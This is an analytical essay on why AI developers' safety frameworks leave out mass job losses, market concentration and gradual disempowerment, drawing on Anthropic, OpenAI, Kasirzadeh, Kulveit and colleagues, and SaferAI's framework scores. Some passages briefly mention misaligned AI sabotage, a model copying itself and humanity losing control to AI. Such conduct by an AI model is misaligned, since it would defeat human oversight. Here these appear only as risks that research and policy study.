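In its June framework, Anthropic bases its recommendations for the United States mainly on the unemployment rate:

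| Unemployment | Examples of what Anthropic recommends or suggests |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Investment accounts for all working-age adults; temporary top-ups for people who have to take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for employers that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; payments for people whose insurance has run out; rules and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers |
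| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support; possible new measures such as a universal basic income, taxes on AI use and a public wealth fund |

Almost all of these measures need legislation or public money. Independent researchers also address their proposals mainly to governments. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), for example, offers policymakers a framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts" for AI's effects on work.

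The case is at least as strong for market concentration, because it would be odd to rely on a dominant firm to limit its own power. A competition authority can demand documents from every company in an industry, block a merger or go to court to break up a dominant firm.

However, governments may use their tools badly. Anthropic notes that many US states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, and that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection. Evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. Governments may also wait for better forecasts before they act. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

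Unlike governments, developers know what their unreleased models can do and decide when to sell them. Anthropic writes that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and help with job searches may fail to restore full employment, and policymakers will have to consider the pace of the rollout. The competence argument is a reason to make governments responsible for supporting workers, but it does not show that developers have nothing to contribute.

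### If one developer holds back

If Anthropic kept a model off the market to protect accountants, employers could buy a similar one from OpenAI or Google and dismiss the accountants anyway. Anthropic writes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". The firm could be an AI developer or an employer that adopts AI, but the reasoning applies to both. Developers also cannot easily agree to slow down together, because competition law may prohibit rivals from jointly restricting what they sell. A government could impose the same rule on every developer.

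Anthropic uses similar reasoning for the risks its Responsible Scaling Policy does cover. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for, so it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

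Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its models until it can. If a single competitor develops a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

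Only part of this reasoning applies to jobs. One company's restraint may well fail to save them, but being overtaken by a careless rival would not make the losses worse, because an accountant loses the same job whichever company's model does the work. But with biological weapons, it matters a great deal whether the leading model has good safeguards.

Restraint can sometimes make a difference. Suppose a model would replace 2 million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, and the nearest competitor is three months behind. Holding the model back for those three months would let each worker earn another $12,500, or $25 billion in total. Customers would lose three months of savings, which might be worth more, so the delay could still be a mistake. Anthropic says its economic proposals aim to buy time, "month by month, and year by year", and it already promises to delay models because of catastrophic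 risks when it has a clear lead.

The collective-action argument also doesn't explain why the policy omits jobs altogether. When Anthropic decided that it could not promise certain safeguards alone, it kept them as recommendations for the whole industry. It could treat job losses the same way, for example by recommending that all developers warn governments before releasing a model that can do most office work more cheaply than people. Its June framework contains similar recommendations, but they are in a separate document and mostly concern what governments should do.

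In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. But they argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has. The same would be true of jobs, because a company that leaves a problem to governments it expects to be slow has some responsibility for getting them to act. Anthropic complained in February that governments were acting slowly on AI safety and giving priority to competitiveness and growth.

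The argument hardly applies to market dominance or to insiders. If the dominant company sells less, its competitors gain customers and it becomes less dominant. If a company restricts its executives' access to its most powerful models, those executives become less dangerous whatever other companies do.

### What developers do instead

Anthropic studies job losses through programmes outside its scaling policy. It set up the Economic Futures Program in 2025 to fund research, hold policy forums and publish data on how people use its model Claude at work. The first research awards ranged from $10,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also published proposals from outside the company, including taxes on automation, but said they were not necessarily its own positions.

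The programme grew considerably in June 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported for the Associated Press that the new money would pay for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the fund's priorities include modernising income support and giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the company's model of the US economy, which lets readers enter their own predictions about AI and see the economic results.

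These programmes commit Anthropic to spending money and publishing research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the company is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. In its June framework, the company promises to pay its "fair share" but gives no figure. Anthropic encourages business customers to retrain staff and plan how to use the time AI saves, but does not require them to keep anyone employed.

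None of this makes a release depend on an economic finding. Like a safety framework, the June framework sets thresholds and responses in advance, but its main threshold is the national unemployment rate, and the government has to respond. In a US labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 5% to 10% would put another 8.5 million people out of work. At that point Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement, which might delay a model if they applied to developers.

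OpenAI's best-known proposal is about ownership. In June it named "widely shared" gains as one of its goals. Huamani reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a public wealth fund with Senator Bernie Sanders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI might donate 1–5% of its shares so that taxpayers would not have to pay for the fund.

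Altman wants other large US AI companies to contribute about 5% of their equity each, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *OpenAI提议向美国政府提供5%股权，以争取政策支持* (2026). His model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Contributions would be voluntary, and the details were unsettled in July. OpenAI has also published essays on the "next economy" since August in its *Intelligence Age* series.

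A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or roughly $150 for each person in the United States. The annual dividend would be much smaller. The proposal would commit OpenAI to giving up shares if it reached an agreement. But the proposal concerns who receives the profits from AI, and nothing in the reported terms would delay a release.

A public stake in AI companies could make regulation harder, because the government would earn more when the companies did. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. That suspicion is a reason to doubt that developers are handing the problem to a neutral authority, though it does not make the fund a bad idea.

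### Reporting without deciding

Critics can agree that companies should not decide how many job losses are acceptable and still ask them to report the losses they expect. A weather service forecasts floods without deciding who must evacuate. Before a major release, a developer could publish an estimate of which jobs its model can do and at what cost. It could do this without a public mandate, the power to tax or its competitors' cooperation.

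Anthropic already accepts much of this principle. It asks governments to require AI companies, itself included, to report on how customers use their models and how this affects workers. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant danger in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. If it uses the comparison with other companies to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain that comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic could publish a similar report on jobs even if it could not prevent any job losses.

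The best reply is that this information belongs in public statistics. Developers have reasons to distort their own forecasts, since a claim that a model can replace a million workers serves as both a warning to governments and an advertisement to employers. Each developer also has data only on its own customers, and Anthropic concedes that its data "cannot tell the whole story". A government agency could collect comparable figures from every developer and combine them with employment records. If the document that executives use to approve releases included a forecast of job losses, the forecast would either have no effect or give executives a decision that, under the legitimacy argument, they should not make.

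This is a good reason to make a public agency mainly responsible for measurement. It is a weaker reason for developers to wait, because there is no data on how customers use a model until it is released. Developers could give the agency their test results and expected prices before release, and leave the forecast to its economists.

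## The case that slow economic and political harms can be catastrophic

Both defences of the frameworks' scope rely partly on the idea that people could repair the damage from job losses or concentrated markets, given time and a willing government. Some researchers who study AI catastrophes think slow changes could destroy people's ability to repair it. If they are right, the omitted harms could be as serious as any on the developers' lists, even if nobody attacks anyone and every AI model does what its users ask.

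### Harm without an attacker or an accident

Much of the vocabulary for this critique comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, people usually sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, because a technology can change the conditions under which people compete and so push even careful, well-meaning people towards harmful choices.

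Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which made war more likely. Historians still dispute this, but if it is true, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as designed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, like Google DeepMind's later paper, treat a structural risk as one that would stay about the same if a single person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

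The article lists monopolistic markets and labour displacement as possible structural effects of AI, but it describes them only as negative socioeconomic outcomes and doesn't argue that either could be catastrophic. It shows that a list of risks covering only misuse and accidents is incomplete, but it doesn't show how bad the missing risks are.

Accidents and structural harms overlap. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though it had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Most people would call this an accident, but competition helped to cause it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a commentary, notes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. A developer therefore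 can't justify leaving out a harm just by calling it structural, since competition also contributes to the accidents that frameworks cover.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that social harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster, for example by seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

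Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

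The trigger in this story is a cyberattack, which most of the frameworks already cover, so a developer might prevent the collapse by preventing the attack. But the story suggests that harms outside the frameworks can make the listed ones worse. Suppose such an attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a stable society, and a 1 in 100 chance in a society with mass unemployment and little trust. The social damage would make the attack ten times as likely to cause permanent collapse, and a developer that assumed society would stay as it is today would miss the increase.

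The scenario is a thought experiment, so it illustrates how a collapse might happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

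Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to act on them. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and requires monitoring and computer simulations. This is a good reason for research, but it doesn't yet give a developer any result that would justify delaying a model.

### How people could lose influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen slowly, without a final shock. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state while output grows and AI systems follow instructions. They quote an earlier account by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described an existential catastrophe in which evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or core values.

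Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which the researchers think may matter even more, is that institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation.

| | Why it needs people today | What could happen if AI took over their part |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their pay on what firms produce | Households have less to spend, so firms have less reason to produce what people want |
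| State | Governments need taxpayers, and need soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders | Governments live off taxes on AI profits, and AI surveillance makes protest less effective |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their communities tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas whether or not these help people |

The claim that institutions depend on people is the best supported part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of output. They also cite historical research suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. "Rentier states", which live largely off oil or similar revenue, show what can happen when governments depend less on their citizens. They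 have less need to tax their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

The analogy with oil states has limits. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, with institutions it built before it found any. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. These cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still need other people's work, and no country has yet tested what happens when its government needs hardly anyone's work.

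Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI will outcompete people in nearly every role. They give a reason to take the possibility seriously. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could do the complex ones too. But if plenty of valuable work remained for people, most of the later steps in their argument would be much weaker.

Given that assumption, they argue that firms and governments would adopt AI even if many people disliked the result. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision could lose business to faster competitors, and a country that did so could fall behind its rivals. Expectations would speed up the change, because students have little reason to spend years training for a job they expect to disappear.

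In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI is taking over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A few years of rising pay therefore wouldn't refute the argument, but the argument is also harder to test, because both rising and falling wages would be consistent with it.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Governments can redistribute income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might leave households dependent on a government that no longer needs their work or their taxes. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and workers receive 60% of it, or $18 trillion. AI then doubles output to $60 trillion, but the workers' share falls to 10%, or $6 trillion. If the government taxes AI companies and pays households $15 trillion, their total income from work and benefits is $21 trillion. That is more than before, but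 over two-thirds of it now comes from the government.

Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden, because it fixes the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state while the state has less reason to listen to them. If they are right, the existence of benefit systems and tax powers isn't enough to show that governments can remedy mass job losses, because people would also need some way to make governments keep paying.

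Companies can also turn economic power into political and cultural power. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly lobby against limits on replacing workers, then use the extra profits to gain more influence. Governments might respond by regulating what AI-generated material people see, but that would give them more control over what citizens know about their own government.

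The historical examples show that this can happen, but not that it usually succeeds. Tobacco companies, for example, eventually faced high taxes and advertising bans in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues need to claim only that the links between institutions don't automatically favour ordinary people, so nobody should assume that checks and balances will hold.

The step from lost influence to catastrophe is the most speculative part of the argument. In the milder version, people stay rich but can no longer direct the economy or the state. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They quote researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity goes extinct because it gradually hands control to AI, but this is one person's judgement.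 Whether the milder version counts as a catastrophe depends on how much people value governing themselves when they are already comfortable.

### Would people stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, they would struggle to coordinate to stop it, because the process would weaken the tools they would use. Strikes don't work against an employer that doesn't need workers, and a government with AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens might lose ground to one that didn't. The researchers still believe people can intervene, and suggest taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may decide and international coordination. But they concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

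In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat technology as the driver of events and underestimate society's response. In his reading, the feedback loops in their scenarios only increase the danger, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, open conflict and differences between countries to slow, divert or reverse the process.

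Jedlička also emphasises that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to strikes and new laws well before the unemployment arrived. He uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society caused by people's expectation of extremely advanced AI.

Some of this criticism is unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution before arguing that AI would weaken them. They also cite Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrains societies on a large scale, even if each can make less competitive choices for a while. But they don't really weigh the strength of resistance against these pressures. Timing is crucial because workers have the most bargaining power while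 employers still need them. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about what could happen if people waited too long to resist than as a forecast that they will wait too long.

Jedlička's alternative isn't much better, since a violent conflict over AI could also be catastrophic. But his objection helps defenders of the frameworks in one respect, because a slow process would not meet OpenAI's requirement of sudden or irremediable harm if societies could still reverse it.

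### Harm that no single model causes

A framework can also exclude slow harms through its definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic's original 2023 policy described large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it. Kasirzadeh objected in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) that several models might together cause a catastrophe even if each one was below the danger threshold.

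Suppose ten companies' models each cost workers $25 billion a year in lost pay. If lost pay counts as damage, the $250 billion total would reach the scale in Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk, which mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but no single model would. And if employers could have used any of the ten models to replace the same staff, each developer could truthfully say that the jobs would have been lost even without its model.

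Kasirzadeh also criticised the word "directly", because AI might contribute to a catastrophe through a long chain of events. It could set off an arms race that ends in war, or spread misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democracy. A strict reading of the word would even have excluded a terrorist attack planned with a model's help, because the terrorist directly causes the deaths. Anthropic clearly meant to include such attacks, so it already accepted that a human decision could come between the model and the harm. Job losses involve many more such decisions, by employers, customers and governments.

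The 2026 definition no longer has this fault. It covers the most severe potential harms "from advanced AI", and they don't have to come from a single model or be caused directly. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI includes sabotage that only raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, which is an indirect harm.

However, the thresholds in Anthropic's policy are still much narrower than its definition of a catastrophic risk. Unemployment that destabilised the world economy could fit the definition without crossing any threshold. OpenAI's document for regulators also still has a version of the earlier problem, since its numerical examples refer to losses from a single incident.

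A better definition doesn't make the harm easier to measure. Kasirzadeh suggested software that would simulate complex causal chains, but she doubted that anyone could reliably predict indirect effects over long periods. She proposed either revising the frameworks with a wider range of experts or adding separate frameworks for the broader threats. She also suggested building the frameworks into regulation.

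### What Anthropic's chief executive says

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and work far faster than anyone else. They might have hostile aims of their own, help terrorists or help someone seize power. But even if they joined the world economy peacefully, Amodei thinks they could create severe risks by "causing mass unemployment or radically concentrating wealth". His last category of risk is the destabilising effect of very rapid change in general.

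Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the essay, he agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, but explains why he expects it to differ from earlier technologies. When machines replaced farm workers, people could move to factories, but AI might learn the new jobs as quickly as people do. New machines have also usually left gaps for people to fill, such as loading raw materials. Such gaps may not last with AI, because developers look for their models' weaknesses at every release and train the next model to overcome them.

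Some economists argue that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything, because they could specialise in the work where AI's advantage was smallest. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, even the small costs of dealing with people might make them not worth hiring, and their wages could be very low in any case. But he accepts that the labour market might eventually adapt. His essay makes a stronger case for a potentially enormous shock than for permanent damage, which is the main concern of Kulveit and colleagues.

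Besides job losses, he warns in the essay of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars and the political influence they would bring. Fortune (2026) reported that he and his six co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth because of such concerns.

### Inconsistency or division of work

Amodei treats mass unemployment as a danger to civilisation, but his company's policy on catastrophic risks has no threshold for it. This may be a sensible division of work, since a company can take a danger seriously and still leave others to handle it. Amodei's essay makes a similar division. He groups the dangers from hostile AI, terrorists and seizures of power as security risks, and discusses the economy on the assumption that those have been solved. His first recommendation on jobs is to collect accurate data about which ones AI is displacing.

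Researchers who consider slow harms catastrophic also look mostly beyond individual models for solutions. Kulveit and colleagues write that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because society could drift away from human interests while every system worked as intended. A developer that tested one model before release would probably not detect that drift. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track AI's share of economic output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

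Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies for different parts of society, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI replacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

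Anthropic's economic researchers need a way to warn the people who decide on releases, and the policy does not provide one. The policy also defines catastrophic risk by severity, not by what a developer can test or control, and commits Anthropic to an "overall risk assessment" in every Risk Report. That assessment is incomplete if it leaves out one of the five civilisational dangers the chief executive has identified. Anthropic could remove the inconsistency by stating that the policy covers only certain kinds of catastrophe and naming who is responsible for the others.

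Anthropic could also assess severe economic disruption in its next Risk Report without adding a threshold or promising to hold back a model. The risks in the policy's table are only the minimum, and each report has to explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

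## The case that developers' choice of scope narrows what counts as safety

Some critics object to companies that sell AI deciding what AI safety means. They would be dissatisfied even if Anthropic added job losses to its next Risk Report, because Anthropic would still be choosing the report's scope.

This objection often combines two claims. The first is that developers leave out the harms that follow from selling their product because they want to sell it. The second is that once "safe" means that a model has passed the developers' tests, research funders, evaluators, journalists and lawmakers concentrate on the same few risks, even if no one intended that. Someone could reject the first claim and still accept the second.

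### Whose terms

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, the journal *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. They called the "prevailing technical agenda for AI safety" inadequate. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from existing products.

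Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach to AI safety rather than a purely technical one. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, from Lazar's research group, explains that this means studying AI's risks as part of the wider social systems it belongs to. Suppose a hospital replaces its medical secretaries with an AI model. Technical tests might show that the model rarely makes mistakes and refuses dangerous requests. A sociotechnical researcher would also want to know what happened to the secretaries, whether patients could still reach a person, and how much the hospital now depended on one supplier.

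Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford University that November. It brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society describes community advocacy groups as a "notable omission" from much work on AI safety, but says their precise role remains an open question. This is a gap in the critics' case, because if developers shouldn't decide alone what counts as safety, someone has to work out who should join them and what happens when they disagree.

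The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is more hostile to the industry. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) urge people who oppose corporate consolidation and economic injustice to confront the AI industry. They argue in the executive summary that the public can't meaningfully hold these firms accountable without tackling the power they already have. On this view, a jobs threshold in OpenAI's framework would achieve little, because OpenAI would choose the number, run the test and interpret the result.

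The AI Now Institute disagrees with developers partly about which dangers are real, as well as about who gets to list them. In November 2026, it described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as distinguishing real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to established methods of risk assessment.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a less political version of the critique, arguing that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI systems on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. By this standard, a developer couldn't dismiss job losses as simply not a safety issue. It could still leave them out of its framework if it concluded that its staff could prevent more harm by working on pathogens.

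The critics and one group of defenders agree that a company has no right to decide how many job losses are acceptable. These defenders conclude that it should leave job losses out of its framework. The critics answer that leaving them out is also a decision, because other people may treat the framework's list of risks as an account of what is dangerous.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers that choose the scope of their own policies could at least explain their choices. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

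One criterion, worth 5% of the total, is whether a company clearly justifies and documents its exclusions. A company can meet it by covering all the main risks on the researchers' checklist, including different forms of loss of control, or by giving strong reasons for what it leaves out. Those reasons should draw on scientific literature, threat models that outsiders can inspect, or the judgement of named outside experts.

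| Developer | Score for justifying exclusions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 16% |
| Cohere | 10% | 8% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |

On the researchers' scale, 50% means a company has addressed the point moderately well but left important gaps. OpenAI earned that score partly by explaining why it had moved nuclear weapons to its research list. It lost marks for saying persuasion didn't meet its criteria without specifying which ones. The researchers also thought requiring a risk to be measurable might be too strict.

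Anthropic wrote that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood to include". Stelling and colleagues replied that poor understanding was a reason to study the threat further. Google DeepMind covered all four broad areas that Stelling and colleagues expected, but didn't explain why it had left out particular forms of loss of control, such as a model copying itself. Meta listed its criteria for including risks without showing how the risks it excluded failed to meet them. Amazon gave no reason for omitting manipulation or loss of control.

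The scores are partly out of date. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and Meta and xAI have since added risks. Meta's current statement that some gradual or partly repairable harms fall outside its criteria might also earn it more than 10%. The scoring involves judgement, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Still, disagreement over a few marks wouldn't change the general result, since five of the twelve companies gave no justification.

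The researchers' checklist for this criterion doesn't include job losses, so no company could lose marks for failing to mention them. These numbers therefore don't measure how well anyone explained leaving them out.

### Do developers omit what they sell?

Developers have a commercial reason to leave job losses out. If a model does $50,000 worth of accounting for $5,000, the $45,000 saving persuades an employer both to buy the model and to dismiss an accountant. Unlike a block on dangerous biology requests, a limit on replacing workers would restrict the sales that pay for the developer's business.

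However, an incentive to omit a risk doesn't prove that developers omitted it for that reason. Good evidence would be a draft framework showing that executives removed a jobs threshold to protect sales, or testimony from employees who had proposed one. A consistent pattern in what developers include and omit would be weaker evidence, but it could still help if other explanations fitted the pattern less well.

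The cuts that Lazar and Nelson describe fit the idea that companies prefer research on future dangers to expensive work on present ones. But many technology companies were cutting staff of all kinds at the time. Trust and safety teams also mostly deal with abusive content and behaviour, not unemployment.

The missing explanations in SaferAI's study are also weak evidence of a commercial motive, because developers evidently neglect to explain omissions even when the omitted risk is a standard topic in AI safety. Amazon left out loss of control without giving a reason, and xAI did the same for automated AI research. Developers' silence about jobs could come from the same neglect.

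Some choices also seem bad for business. OpenAI requires itself to halt development if a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, and restrictions on cyber capabilities affect programmers who pay for the product. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework looks more convenient, although Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI had already released o1 after rating it "Medium" for persuasion. The category could still have blocked a later release.

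Outside researchers helped to create the focus on catastrophe, which also weakens the claim about motive. METR, which proposed the frameworks, doesn't sell AI models. Anthropic credited METR's idea in its 2025 policy, along with emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, refined its list of risks with METR and SaferAI. According to passages quoted by Stelling and colleagues, G42 prioritized capabilities that had a large potential impact and that it could feasibly measure and monitor. Its initial list contained biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

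So people with no product to protect can arrive at a narrow list. A commercial motive could still explain why companies adopted their idea so readily, or why nobody inside a developer pushed to extend it to jobs. This weaker claim is plausible but hard to test without access to the companies' internal discussions. Lazar and Nelson's question also remains, because a small group of specialists can overlook what matters to other people even if they work outside the companies.

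### Whether others follow the list

Developers' choice of scope could narrow what counts as safety even if no one intends it to. Developers publish a list of dangers, evaluators learn to test for them, and lawmakers ask for the tests that already exist. Journalists then report the results as evidence about whether a model is safe. Each group may act sensibly, but together they could make it harder to draw attention to a danger outside the list.

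SaferAI's method offers some support for this case. Its checklist of the main risks from chatbots lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, including through automated AI research. Two criteria, on coverage of known risks and reasons for exclusions, together make up 10% of the total score. A framework could satisfy both without mentioning employment. Yet the sources the researchers cite for the main risks include the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks that covers jobs and concentrated power.

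Coggins and colleagues used the whole of that catalogue. It has 24 categories, and they compared each with OpenAI's framework:

| What OpenAI's framework asks for | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities |
| Some research | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; competitive pressure |
| Neither, though OpenAI may evaluate them if it wishes | 18 | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; the devaluation of human effort |

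SaferAI gave OpenAI 63% for its treatment of known risks, the highest score of the twelve. Coggins and colleagues judged that OpenAI prioritised evaluation in only three of 24 categories. Both results can be correct, since SaferAI asked mainly about catastrophic risks and Coggins and colleagues asked about all 24 categories. But a reader who saw only the 63% could easily think OpenAI had covered most of what could go wrong.

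The number of categories OpenAI left out doesn't show whether it chose badly. One category might contain a danger that could kill millions of people and another a minor nuisance, so a company could sensibly concentrate on three categories.

SaferAI marked down several companies for omitting manipulation, so it didn't simply copy the developers' lists. The lists may be similar because SaferAI and the developers read the same research, not because the frameworks influenced SaferAI. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare what evaluators tested and what funders paid for before and after September 2023, ideally alongside a field in which companies published no such lists.

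The developers' frameworks may have reinforced the narrow focus of AI safety, but they can't have created it. Lazar and Nelson were already complaining about a narrow technical agenda before any framework existed. The UK had by then announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, so public money for AI safety didn't begin with the developers' policies.

Governments have used "safety" in both broad and narrow senses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety issues and called for independent audits. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that policymakers must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, worried that even this speech tied policy to the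 idea of "safe AI". But the speech also shows that a politician could use the term without limiting it to a short list of catastrophes.

Lawmakers in California and the EU have since built the developers' frameworks into legal requirements, which is probably the best evidence that the lists have an effect outside the companies. But xAI and OpenAI have also adjusted their lists to suit regulators.

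Some evaluators consider risks beyond those that developers list. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies across six domains, and its reviewers identified the industry's move into military AI as an emerging risk of current harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the UK government published with reviewers from civil society as well as industry, discusses AI's effects on labour markets. Its wider coverage gives some support to the view that who takes part affects which risks are considered.

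The claim is least convincing for journalists. Newspapers report predictions of mass unemployment prominently, and Amodei's warnings about white-collar jobs drew wide attention, so the public is aware of the danger. Developers' choice of scope is more likely to affect the people who grade and regulate frameworks, because they need an agreed set of risks before they can compare companies.

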